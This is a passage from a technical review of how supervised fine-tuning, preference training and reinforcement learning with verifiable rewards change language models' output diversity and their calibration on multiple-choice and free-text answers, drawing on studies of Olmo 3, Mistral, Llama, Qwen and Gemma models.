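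Karouzos and colleagues call the narrowing among correct responses genuine. On maths problems, all correct responses give the same result, so this narrowing affects how the model reaches or explains the answer, not its uncertainty about the answer. The spread of answers shrinks when wrong results disappear. On GSM8K, every model got at least one of its 16 responses right on 94% to 97% of the questions. The claim that tuning removes only errors and alternative presentations holds up fairly well there.

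On TruthfulQA, the tuned models lost correct answers without becoming more accurate. The base model's first answer was right on 10.0% of questions, and at least one of its 16 answers was right on 28.5%. These figures were 8.6% and 19.3% for the final Think model, and 8.1% and 19.6% for Instruct. Every model's accuracy was very low, which suggests strict scoring, but that applied to the base model too.

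Repeated sampling can also help less when a model's samples agree more. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the Think model's by only 0.4, but the Think model was already at 93% and had less room to improve. A comparison on algebra problems avoids this difficulty, because both models were right about 49% of the time before voting. Voting added 15 points for an RL-Zero model and 7 for a Think model with its reasoning switched off. The RL-Zero model's correct responses were about twice as varied as the Think model's.

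### Different wording and different reasoning steps

Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) separated wording from meaning more directly in *BODHI*, though they tested verifiable-reward training, not preference training. They collected about 20,000 correct solutions to 235 competition maths questions, split them into steps, and used a language model to merge steps that meant the same. This produced a tree for each question that branches wherever solutions take different next steps.

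The researchers gave a model the solution up to a branch and measured the entropy of its choice between two continuations. The continuations expressed the same step in different words in one test and were different steps in the other.

Across four model families, RLVR models had lower entropy between steps than models trained by SFT on a stronger model's solutions. Entropy between wordings was also significantly lower in three of the four. The gap was larger for steps than for wordings in three families, but in one of those the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.11). So RLVR narrowed the choice of reasoning steps as well as the phrasing, although the evidence that it narrowed steps more is mixed.

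The same effect appeared in sampled text. Saha and colleagues sampled 128 continuations from each of 200 starting points and grouped them by meaning. After RLVR, the largest group's share rose by 3 percentage points in Qwen3-8B, and the number of groups fell by about 2. In Gemma 3 12B, the share rose by 7 points and the number of groups fell by about 8.

Experiments on mazes show that RLVR can remove good options along with bad ones. A Qwen model solved 7.6% of the mazes after SFT and 13.0% after further RLVR. When the researchers blocked every move into a wall, the SFT model solved 62.6% and the RLVR model solved 39.2%. RLVR had taught the model to avoid illegal moves, but it had also concentrated the model on fewer legal routes. It also made the model better at recovering from mistakes, raising the probability of backing out of a dead end from under 1% to 15%.

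This seems to conflict with the Olmo 3 results, where RLVR slightly increased the Think line's diversity. But Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning before measuring diversity, whereas the maths part of *BODHI* concerns reasoning steps. Both results could hold, because a model could use fewer methods and still give final answers that are just as varied.

### How much of the style was there before tuning?

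*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) argues that tuning isn't the source of the familiar AI style. The study counted 24 features, such as headings, bullet points, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", in essays by 13 models, and compared their frequency with their frequency in human text. The models included four pairs of a base model and its tuned version, and no pair showed a statistically significant difference (p > 0.25 for each).

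Tuning may still have had an effect. On average, features went from 8 times their human frequency to 105 times in OLMo 1B, from 4.0 to 10.9 in Llama 3.2 3B and from 2.9 to 7.0 in Mistral 7B. The average fell only in Llama 3.1 8B, from 12.4 to 10.6. A few extreme features dominate these averages, so even a large change can fail the test. In the tuned OLMo model, headings account for more than four-fifths of the total. The Mistral comparison also mixes two versions of the model.

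The base models already used these features 3 to 12 times as often as human writers. Mahapatra attributes this partly to the prompts, which all ask for expository essays, while the human text includes every kind of document. Some of the style that people blame on preference training therefore appears without any tuning. The study doesn't test whether responses to the same prompt resemble one another, so it is not evidence that tuned models keep their variety of content.

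### Narrower than what?

A base model's responses may be too varied or not varied enough, so the base model may be a poor standard for judging a tuned model's variety. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) use human responses as the standard instead. They measure the probability that two independent responses to a prompt match, and divide the model's probability by the human probability.

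Suppose doctors given the cough case split 70/20/10 over the three diagnoses. Two doctors picked at random then agree with probability 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54. Two answers sampled from a model that splits 95/3/2 agree with probability 0.90, so the ratio of the model's agreement to the doctors' is 0.90/0.54 = 1.67. The model's answers vary too little if this ratio is above 1 and too much if it is below 1.

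Skobelev and colleagues applied this to four instruction-tuned models writing Python programs, using similarity of program structure instead of exact matches. Two Gemma models were less varied than human programmers and two Qwen models were more varied, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. SFT on human programs moved all four ratios towards 1. Some of the Qwen models' extra variety may have come from errors, because the human programs had all passed their tests while the models' programs only had to be valid Python. Opinion surveys gave a similar result, except that no model was clearly more varied than humans before SFT.

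They also prove that the gap between the two matching probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. At a divergence of 0.01, for example, the gap is at most 0.1. SFT that closely fits its data must therefore reproduce how varied or narrow that data is. This supports the view that the Think line's early loss came from its examples and not from SFT as a method.

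### Temperature, templates and written reasoning

Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the base model's recommended temperature is 1.0. Switching the base model from its recommended settings to theirs lowered its embedding distance by 11% on average, far less than the 62% drop during the Think line's SFT. They ran this check only on the base model.

Chat templates are a more serious problem. A template adds fixed markers to the user's prompt to show where each speaker's turn begins. Tuned models normally receive these markers and base models often don't, so a comparison may vary the prompt format as well as the model. Khoriaty and colleagues, for example, gave their base model raw prompts. Karouzos and colleagues cite a finding by Yun and colleagues (2025) that templates themselves reduce diversity. This confound mainly affects the step from base model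 to SFT. Comparing SFT and DPO models that use the same template avoids it, so the measured loss at DPO is more trustworthy.

Written reasoning might also narrow the final answers. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without reasoning, and they report that diversity didn't recover on any task. But in their own scores, the final Think model's embedding distance roughly doubled on all three summarisation tasks, rising from 0.16 to 0.32 on one of them, where the base model scored 0.35. The summaries also became much worse, so the added variety may not be useful. On maths, code and value questions, diversity stayed low with or without reasoning, which points to a change in the model itself.

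### How much of the loss belongs to preference training?

In the final Olmo 3 models, DPO accounts for 23 of the 66 points of diversity that the Instruct line lost, or about a third, and for 4 points of the Think line's net loss of 62. But DPO came after SFT and could only remove what SFT had left. It removed 37% of that remainder in the Instruct line and about 11% in the Think line. No version of Olmo 3 went straight from the base model to DPO, so these figures don't show what preference training would do on its own.

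Earlier evidence on RLHF also varies by task. Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with SFT in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). According to Skobelev and colleagues' account of the results, RLHF reduced lexical and semantic diversity in summarisation, both among responses to one prompt and across prompts, but made no meaningful difference in instruction following.

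Preference training therefore causes some of the loss, but it is often not the main cause, and comparing a base model with a finished assistant will usually overstate its role. Some of the loss it does cause is in content. On TruthfulQA, DPO lowered the share of questions with at least one correct answer among 16 from 21.5% to 13.8% in the Think line, and from 24.0% to 20.8% in the Instruct line. Accuracy on the first answer also fell, so DPO made correct answers rarer without making the models more reliable. RLVR later raised the Think line's share to 19.3%, which suggests that DPO had made many of the correct answers improbable without erasing them.

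## Are tuned models less calibrated on multiple-choice questions?

Tuned models are usually less calibrated than their base models on multiple-choice questions, which are a convenient test because each answer is a single letter and nobody has to group free-text replies by meaning. In most comparisons, the tuned model is more confident than its accuracy justifies, while its base model is close to calibrated. The size of the gap varies widely, though, and part of it appears before any preference training.

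### Reading confidence from a letter

The prompt gives a question, lists the options as A, B, C and D, and ends with a cue such as "Answer:". Researchers record the probability the model assigns to each letter as the next token and treat the most probable letter as its answer.

The letters' probabilities may not add up to 100%, because the model might start its reply with another word. Suppose it gives B 30%, the other letters 10% in total, and words such as "The" or "Let's" the remaining 60%. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) would take 30% as the confidence. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) divides by the letters' total, here 40%, which would give 75%.

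Including solved examples in the prompt matters most for base models. When He and colleagues gave base models a question with no examples, the models looked underconfident because they put little probability on any answer letter. With five solved examples to show the expected format, the larger base models' confidence roughly matched their accuracy. Tuned models were overconfident with or without examples.

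A reliability diagram plots accuracy against average confidence for each of the bins used to compute ECE, often ten of equal width. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it. The twenty answers that illustrated ECE earlier would give two points, one at 90% confidence and 80% accuracy and the other at 60% confidence and 40% accuracy. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* that the diagram often doesn't show how many answers are in each bin, so a point far from the diagonal may represent only a few answers.

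Researchers also differ in whether they score only the top letter or all four. Suppose a model always gives its top letter a probability of 97% and the other three 1% each, but the top letter is right 70% of the time and each of the others 10%. Scoring only the top letter gives an ECE of 0.27. Scoring all four averages one gap of 27 points with three gaps of 9 points, which gives an ECE of 0.135, half the first figure.

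### The GPT-4 plot

The best-known evidence is a pair of reliability diagrams in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). They cover a subset of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The base model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007, so its points lay almost on the diagonal. After further training that ended with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF, the ECE was 0.074. OpenAI scored the probabilities of all four answer letters, so the gap between confidence and accuracy for the top letter alone may have been nearer 0.15.

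Greater accuracy probably doesn't explain the change. The base and RLHF models did equally well, on average, on the multiple-choice parts of the exams OpenAI gave them. But the diagrams use a subset of MMLU instead of those exams, and the report doesn't give either model's accuracy on that subset.

The report also doesn't identify the subset, which could matter a lot. For Llama-2-Chat 70B, a tuned model, He and colleagues found ECEs ranging from 0.05 on high-school government to 0.37 on moral scenarios, both MMLU subjects. The two diagrams also show only the beginning and end of training, so we can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of any SFT before it.

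A tuned model can be worse calibrated than its base model and still be useful. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that on medical exam questions, GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers with similar confidence were right only 55% of the time.

Developers have mostly stopped publishing calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports or model cards of nine more recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Outsiders can still test one of the nine, Olmo 3, because its training stages are published.

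### Overconfidence without preference training

On MMLU with five examples in the prompt, He and colleagues found that the 33-billion-parameter Llama 1 had an average confidence of 58.0% and an accuracy of 57.8%. Vicuna, a tuned version of the same model, was only slightly more accurate, at 58.6%, but its average confidence was 76.3%, about 18 points higher.

Vicuna had no preference training. Its developer, LMSYS, describes this version as Llama after SFT on about 125,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their chats with ChatGPT. SFT alone can therefore make a model overconfident. Preference training may still have influenced Vicuna indirectly, because it learned to imitate replies from ChatGPT, which had gone through RLHF.

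SFT doesn't always damage calibration this much. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) reports ECEs of only 0.04 to 0.07 for smaller Vicuna models on three sets of science and common-sense questions. On one of them, the 13-billion-parameter model had an average confidence of 82.6% and an accuracy of 83.1%.

An experiment by He and colleagues bears on whether tuning can change a model's style without changing its uncertainty. They used SFT to teach a 13-billion-parameter Llama to judge whether two questions were duplicates, with answers written in the form "(A)". They trained one version only on the opening bracket, so it learned the format but not the answers, and another only on the letter. On MMLU, the bracket-trained model was about as well calibrated as the base model given five examples in its prompt. The letter-trained model was overconfident, even though spotting duplicate questions has little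 to do with MMLU's subjects.

The experiment shows that format can change without disturbing calibration. The method works because the format and the answer are separate tokens here, so the researchers could train one without the other. Ordinary tuning data doesn't separate them as cleanly, and He and colleagues present the method only as a proof of concept.

Memorisation may explain why SFT causes overconfidence. SFT uses log loss, which rewards accurate probabilities on new examples. But a model that sees the same few thousand responses several times can memorise them, and its loss on them keeps falling as its confidence approaches 100%. Zhu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on two sets of conversations, and in almost every run calibration got worse with more passes through the data. After one pass through the set written by volunteers,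 the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the base model, but its calibration deteriorated quickly in later passes. A more uniform, machine-written set of the same size did more harm. In pretraining, where the data is vast and varied, calibration mostly improved or held steady as training went on.

### Does preference training add to the damage?

Zhu and colleagues found little sign that preference training makes a model less calibrated. When they used PPO to train a model that had already become less calibrated during SFT, its ECE did not rise significantly over three passes. Another study, by He and colleagues, compared two published versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama, one after SFT and one after PPO. Confidence rose at both stages, whether or not accuracy did.

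Xiao and colleagues attribute the miscalibration to preference training. They extend the earlier work on preference collapse, arguing that a model that has learned to concentrate its probability on one response also concentrates it on one answer letter, whether or not that letter is right. They measured ECEs of 0.142 to 0.201 in four tuned models, on a mixture of MMLU, medical and elementary science questions. For one of the four, a version of Llama 3.1 called Tulu, they also plot ECE from the base model through SFT to DPO.

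| | Zhu and colleagues | He and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | LLaMA 7B | Llama 1 7B | Four models of 7–8B |
| Preference training | PPO on GPT-4's rankings, few weights trained | PPO on human preferences | DPO in three of the four |
| Compared with | The model after SFT | The model after SFT | Mostly no earlier stage |
| Result | ECE barely changes | Confidence rises further | ECE of 0.14–0.20 at the end |

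The RLHF in Zhu and colleagues' study was unusually light. To save computing power they used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Their own SFT runs show that LoRA does much less harm to calibration than training all the weights. A small effect from RLHF with LoRA therefore says little about RLHF without it. (LoRA is not complete protection, since He and colleagues also used it for the model that became overconfident from learning letters.)

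The range of 0.14 to 0.20 comes from models that Xiao and colleagues deliberately chose for their notably poor calibration, because they wanted hard cases for a repair method. They left out Meta's own tuned Llama 3.1 8B because its calibration was decent. The range therefore shows how poor calibration can get, not how poor it typically is. On another set of science questions, the same four models scored 0.085 to 0.133.

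They also describe one of the four, Vicuna 7B, as a product of RLHF, but the model card for LMSYS's *vicuna 7b v1.5* mentions only SFT. Vicuna has the lowest ECE of the four, at 0.142, and the three DPO models range from 0.156 to 0.201. This is weak evidence that DPO further worsens calibration, because the models also differ in their base model and SFT data.

Some of the apparent difference from GPT-4 comes from the scoring method. Xiao and colleagues also calculate an ECE separately for each answer letter and average the four, which is closer to OpenAI's method. On that measure their models score between 0.087 and 0.098, not far from GPT-4's 0.074.

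The findings are compatible if SFT does much of the initial damage to calibration and the amount preference training adds depends on how strongly it changes the model. The comparison by He and colleagues is the most direct evidence that preference training adds to the damage, because it starts from the same SFT model. But it covers only one small model from 2023, and a rise in confidence is harmful only if accuracy doesn't rise with it.

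### Newer models

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares base and tuned versions of six models on MMLU. It tests each tuned model with its chat template and again with the base model's plain prompt. Using the same prompt for both versions removes the difference in format that complicates many such comparisons.

| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain prompt | ECE, tuned, chat template |
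|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% → 69% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% → 79% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% → 73% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% → 83% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% → 58% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% → 74% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

(The accuracies for tuned models are with the chat template.)

All six tuned models were more accurate than their base models but worse calibrated. The Brier score, which reflects both accuracy and calibration, also got worse for each of them. On average, tuning raised ECE by 0.131 with the plain prompt, and the template added another 0.027, so most of the increase comes from the training rather than the format. After tuning, the smaller model in each family was worse calibrated than the larger one.

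Gemma 3 4B is the extreme case, with an ECE of 0.42 at 58% accuracy, about what a model would get if it gave 100% confidence to every answer it chose. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe scoring all four letters, but the maximum Brier score under that method is about 0.35 at 58% accuracy, and this model's is 0.416. The figures seem to be scores for the top letter alone, which would make them comparable with the range of 0.14 to 0.20 but not with GPT-4's 0.074.

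The result for Llama 3.1 8B also fits poorly with Xiao and colleagues' description of the same model as decently calibrated. They give no calibration figure for it, and the two groups used different prompts and questions. These comparisons also treat tuning as a single step, so they show that the problem persists in newer models but not which stage of tuning causes it.

### What a letter leaves out

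A letter's probability can reflect its position in the list as well as the answer beside it. Suppose a model would give asthma, reflux and whooping cough probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, but it doubles the odds of whichever option comes first. If asthma is option A, its probability rises to 82%. If asthma and whooping cough swap places, asthma's probability falls to 64% for the same patient. ECE doesn't distinguish this error from overconfidence about the diagnosis. Averaging each answer's probability over several orders of the options would reduce this position effect.

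The first token may also differ from the answer the user sees. Tuned models often begin with a word such as "Certainly" or "Sure". If the four answer letters together get only 5% of the probability, rescaling them to 100% describes a reply that the model rarely gives. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2024), who found that first-token probabilities in tuned models don't match the answers in the text. The test also works poorly for models that reason before they answer. If the model skips the reasoning, the test measures only its immediate guess. After the reasoning, the model may already have written "so the answer is B", which makes B nearly certain regardless of any earlier uncertainty.

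Choosing between letters also means that a higher probability for one option leaves less for the others, because the total can't exceed 100%. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues instead presented each option separately as the model's own answer and asked how confident it was. Averaged over the models, the confidences for the four options added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on how they asked. In one method, the model judged whether an answer was true, and the probability of the token "true" was taken as its confidence. All six tuned models were still worse calibrated than their base models on this measure, so the overconfidence isn't just a side effect of choosing a letter.

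A model that is badly overconfident in its multiple-choice answers may still track which ones are likely to be right. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat has an expected calibration error of 0.27 on a set of medical questions, and that adjusting a single temperature reduces it to 0.018.

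## Do repeated free-text answers still reveal how likely the model is to be right?

Most questions people ask a chatbot aren't multiple choice, but researchers can still measure a model's confidence by how often its repeated answers agree. On factual and mathematical questions, this agreement mostly matches accuracy in base models when they answer immediately. In tuned models it often doesn't, and the cleanest comparison of training stages suggests that DPO contributes more to the mismatch than SFT does.

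### From samples to a confidence score

Nakkiran and colleagues call a model semantically calibrated when the level of agreement among its replies to a question matches its accuracy. To measure this, they sample many replies to each question and group them by answer. They take the largest group as the model's answer and that group's share of the replies as its confidence, then compare confidence with accuracy over thousands of questions.

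Suppose that of 50 replies about the cough, 35 say asthma, ten say reflux and five say whooping cough. The model's answer is asthma, with 70% confidence. If the patient actually has reflux, the answer counts as wrong, with no partial credit for the ten correct replies.

The share of replies that give the most common answer tends to overstate the model's confidence, especially when there are few replies. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the more common one makes up 62% of ten replies on average, but only 56% of 50 replies.

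Semantic calibration covers only the top answer. A model could be right about asthma 70% of the time and still divide the other 30% badly between reflux and whooping cough. Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect base models to be calibrated over the full distribution of answers. When there are very many possible answers, even measuring this calibration would take too much computation.

### Why next-token training might produce calibration

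Next-token training scores tokens, not answer classes, so it isn't obvious why it should calibrate a model's probabilities for those classes. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that it does because a miscalibrated model could easily lower its loss by correcting the miscalibration.

Suppose a model's top answer is right only 60% of the time when the model gives it a probability of 70%. We can correct this by multiplying the probability of every reply that gives that answer by 0.643, then rescaling all the probabilities for the question so that they add up to one. This lowers the answer's total probability from 70% to 60% without changing the relative odds of its wordings, and it reduces the average log loss on such questions by 0.033 bits.

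Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, for any way of grouping replies, a model's top answers are perfectly calibrated if and only if no reweighting of this kind lowers its expected loss. They also prove an approximate version, in which reweighting can lower the expected loss of a nearly calibrated model only slightly. Both results hold for log loss and other proper scoring rules.

The rest of the argument assumes that base models have already made every improvement that is easy for them to learn. An earlier theorem about idealised training gives this assumption some support, but nobody has proved it for real language models.

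The argument also needs the correction to be easy to learn. This is a real question because the model writes one token at a time, so it has to start making asthma less likely before any diagnosis appears. The correction above multiplies the probability of each possible next token by

1 − 0.357 × g

where g is the chance that a reply continuing with that token ends up in the top class. (The results then need rescaling to add up to one.) If "Asthma" always leads to a diagnosis of asthma, g is 1 and the factor is 0.643. If "Reflux" never does, the factor is 1. If replies that begin with "The" end in asthma 70% of the time, the factor is 0.75. To apply the correction, the model must be able to estimate where its own reply is heading, even before the first word.

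Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if a model can compute g, a small addition to the network is enough to carry out the correction. They conjecture, but do not prove, that training finds this correction. This leads to the testable prediction that a base model will be calibrated on a set of questions if it can easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, even if it can't identify the right answer.

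SFT also minimises log loss, so under the theory, a model can stay calibrated after it, as long as the model hasn't just memorised its training examples. Preference training and RLVR optimise other objectives, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration after them but doesn't rule it out.

The theory also assumes that correct answers are typical of the text the model learned from. Nakkiran and colleagues name TruthfulQA as a likely exception, because its questions target common misconceptions.

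### Base models pass, but many tuned models don't

Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on base and tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used four datasets: school maths problems (GSM8K), mostly competition-level maths (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia (TriviaQA) and factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT models (SimpleQA). Each prompt included five solved examples, and each model gave 50 replies per question. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, on the maths questions, after reasoning step by step.

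Nearly all the base models, including models with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning first. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. A weak model can be calibrated if its answers to the same question disagree often enough to match its low accuracy. Full-sentence answers were about as well calibrated as short ones, as the theory implies, because a model can predict its answer without predicting its wording.

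To test the theory more directly, Nakkiran and colleagues used LoRA to train copies of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the original models' answer distributions on GSM8K from the question alone. They did this for three styles of answer, giving 15 cases. The original models were better calibrated when their answer distributions were easier to predict. But the cases with both poor predictions and poor calibration were the step-by-step answers and the smallest model's full-sentence answers. The correlation therefore mostly reflects the difference between reasoning and answering immediately, and is only modest evidence for a general rule.

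Many of the tuned models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. Most of these comparisons are between a base model and a finished assistant, and the tuned models' prompts also included chat templates and extra instructions about format, so the comparisons don't show which training stage caused the miscalibration or how much the prompt contributed.

### SFT and DPO in the same Mistral model

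Nakkiran and colleagues separated the training stages by testing the base model Mistral 7B, a version after SFT, and a version after SFT and then DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT models were better calibrated.

This is the cleanest evidence that preference training damages the calibration of free-text answers. It compares models with the same architecture and base weights. The order of the results matches the theory, since base training and SFT both use log loss. The order also matches the reward formula described earlier, which can turn a modest preference for one answer into near-certainty.

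This comparison covers only one model of 7 billion parameters and one DPO recipe. The abstract attributes the broken calibration to "RL instruction-tuning", but DPO isn't reinforcement learning, and the comparison doesn't test RLHF. Agreement between replies can still be used to rank answers when it is miscalibrated, as long as the replies agree more often when the model is right.

### When every reply agrees

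That ranking disappears if the replies always agree. When all ten samples fall into one answer class, the largest share is 100% and the semantic entropy is zero, whether the answer is right or wrong. Among such questions, every comparison of a right answer with a wrong one is therefore a tie, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

This follows from arithmetic and applies only within the group of unanimous questions. When a set also includes questions with split replies, unanimity can help predict which answers are right. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions unanimously and gets 32 of them right. On each of the other 60, the largest class has half the replies, and the model gets 30 of these questions right. The AUROC over all 100 questions is 0.65, because right answers are more often unanimous than wrong ones.

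*The Alignment Tax* measures how often tuning makes a model's replies unanimous. It sampled ten replies to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions. All ten fell into a single cluster on 1.0% of questions for the base version of Qwen3-14B and on 28.5% for the tuned version. The study also followed two other models through their training stages. The table gives the share of questions with a single cluster and, in brackets, the average number of clusters among the ten replies.

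| Model | Base | After SFT | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B → Zephyr | 0.0% (9.28) | 1.5% (8.63) | 4.0% (8.01), DPO |
| Llama 3.1 8B → Tulu 3 | 0.0% (9.46) | 0.0% (9.02) | 0.5% (9.31), DPO and RLVR |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.0% (9.26) | not published | 28.5% (3.58), all tuning |

The study attributes the loss of variety in answers to DPO rather than SFT, but these figures support that only weakly. In the Mistral line, the answers all fell into a single cluster for three of 200 questions after SFT and for eight after DPO. The average number of clusters fell about as much during SFT as during DPO. In the Llama line, SFT reduced the number of clusters and the later stages reversed most of that drop. The large drop is in Qwen3, but no SFT-only version is available, so we can't tell which stage caused it.

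Token entropy gives the claim about DPO better support. In the Mistral line, the average entropy of the next-token probabilities fell by 10% during SFT and by a further 26% during DPO. Token entropy includes uncertainty about wording, though, so these drops don't show that DPO narrowed the choice of answers.

The clusters also don't quite group replies by answer. The study puts two replies together if they share enough pairs of adjacent characters, with a threshold of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Counting spaces, "It is asthma" and "It is not asthma" score 0.79, so they would count as the same answer, while "It is asthma" and "The patient has asthma" score 0.36 and, on their own, would count as different answers.

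The result depends heavily on how replies are grouped. When the study used classifiers that check whether two replies imply each other, the tuned Qwen3 model's replies formed a single cluster on only 6% to 9% of questions, compared with 28.5% when they were grouped by character pairs. The classifiers may err in the other direction, by separating long replies that give the same answer with different details.

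The tuned model's single-cluster share also depends on reply length. The main tests cut replies off after 40 tokens. On 50 of the questions, raising the limit to 100 tokens reduced the share from 32% to 10%, and raising it to 200 reduced it to 8%. Some of that drop occurs simply because longer replies have more room to differ in wording.

Replies that fall into many clusters don't necessarily show how likely the model is to be right. The Qwen3 base model averaged more than nine clusters among ten replies, so by this measure almost every reply was a different answer. If the largest cluster has only one or two replies on nearly every question, its share does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Even on questions where the tuned model's replies differed, semantic entropy was not very informative, with an AUROC of only 0.572. Some of this weakness may come from TruthfulQA, the kind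 of dataset on which Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration.

The comparisons show that some tuned models repeat themselves much more than their base models, and that the effect depends heavily on the training recipe. They don't show how much useful uncertainty was lost. Varied replies don't guarantee calibration elsewhere. Tulu gave varied replies, but Xiao and colleagues found that its answer letters were badly miscalibrated.

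### Reasoning before answering

Step-by-step reasoning can make a model miscalibrated even without preference training. When Nakkiran and colleagues let base models reason through maths problems, the models became underconfident. Tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2 problems.

The underconfidence arises because correct solutions agree with each other, while mistakes tend to produce different answers. Suppose 60% of a model's attempts at a problem reach the right answer and the rest give various wrong ones. The right answer is still easily the most common. If that happens on nearly every problem, the most common answer is right almost 100% of the time, but the confidence, measured as the share of attempts that give that answer, is only 60%.

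This failure fits the theory, under which a model should be calibrated when it can predict its answer before it starts writing. On a hard problem, a model usually can't predict its answer before doing the extra computation that reasoning provides, so it can't adjust its first tokens to correct its confidence. A tuned model that reasons before answering may therefore be miscalibrated for reasons unrelated to preference training.

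A large study of scientific questions seems to contradict this. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, collected 685,000 long responses from 12 tuned models, some of which reason at length before answering. Responses averaged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Of the four confidence measures they tested, only agreement among ten sampled answers was well calibrated.

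They describe the earlier result as limited to short answers and present this as extending it to harder questions. But Nakkiran and colleagues also tested step-by-step maths, where calibration failed.

Different scoring may explain part of the disagreement. Müller and colleagues score every reply, not just the most common answer, and set each reply's confidence to the share of samples that agree with it. If seven of ten replies give one answer and the other three give another, the seven get 70% and the three get 30%. They mainly report the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which shows whether accuracy rises with confidence but not whether the two are equal.

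Suppose the repeated answers to every question split seven to three and the majority answer is always right. Answers with 70% confidence are always right and those with 30% confidence are always wrong. Confidence correlates perfectly with correctness, even though both confidence levels are off by 30 points. On such data, one study could correctly report a perfect correlation and the other could correctly report underconfidence.

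The multiple-choice questions may also make calibration look easier than it is. To avoid bias towards particular letters, the researchers asked the model about each option separately, and it judged whether that option was correct. Three in four options are wrong, and many are probably easy to reject, which would produce many unanimous, correct judgments. But scoring can't be the whole explanation, because Müller and colleagues also report that confidence matched accuracy well in their calibration plots, across models and question types.

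These results don't isolate the effect of preference training. The researchers left base models out of the long-answer test because those models couldn't follow the task well enough. The study therefore shows that agreement between answers can be informative in finished assistants, but not whether it was more informative before tuning.

Müller and colleagues also tested answer letters, and many tuned models put nearly all their probability on one option. In models that reason before answering, this can happen even when repeated answers disagree. For example, if seven out of ten chains of reasoning end in asthma and three in reflux, the model may be 99% sure of its answer after each chain, although only 70% of the answers are asthma.

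### Confidence within a chain of reasoning

Confidence can also change as a chain of reasoning goes on. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) further trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an already tuned model, in three ways on the same pool of maths problems. They trained one version with SFT on correct solutions from a larger model, another with RLVR, and a third with on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match a larger model's token probabilities at each step. None of these is preference training, so differences between the versions show how other kinds of tuning can affect confidence.

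Li and colleagues measured how strongly the model's next-token probabilities favour the leading tokens, rather than how often sampled answers agree. This score can rank answers, but it can't be calibrated in the strict sense because it isn't a percentage. They tested whether the score before reasoning starts predicts which problems the model will solve. They also tested whether, once reasoning ends, a vote among the most confident 10% of solutions beats a vote among all of them. The figures are averages over four sets of maths problems.

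| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all solutions vote | Accuracy, most confident 10% vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| RLVR | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The RLVR model's early confidence tended to be higher on problems it went on to fail (AUROC 0.320). Its confidence over finished solutions was more useful. Selecting solutions with high confidence raised its accuracy by 5.4 points, whereas the same method lowered the accuracy of the SFT and distilled models by about 5 points each.

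Li and colleagues traced the difference by comparing confidence in correct and incorrect solutions token by token on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems. In the RLVR model, confidence was nearly equal at first and diverged once the model had settled on an approach. In the SFT model, correct solutions had higher confidence for most of their length, so bad attempts can be abandoned early. Cutting off low-confidence attempts until only 30% of the tokens remained raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 18.8% to 26.9%. In the distilled model, correct solutions had higher confidence early on, but incorrect ones had higher confidence by the end.

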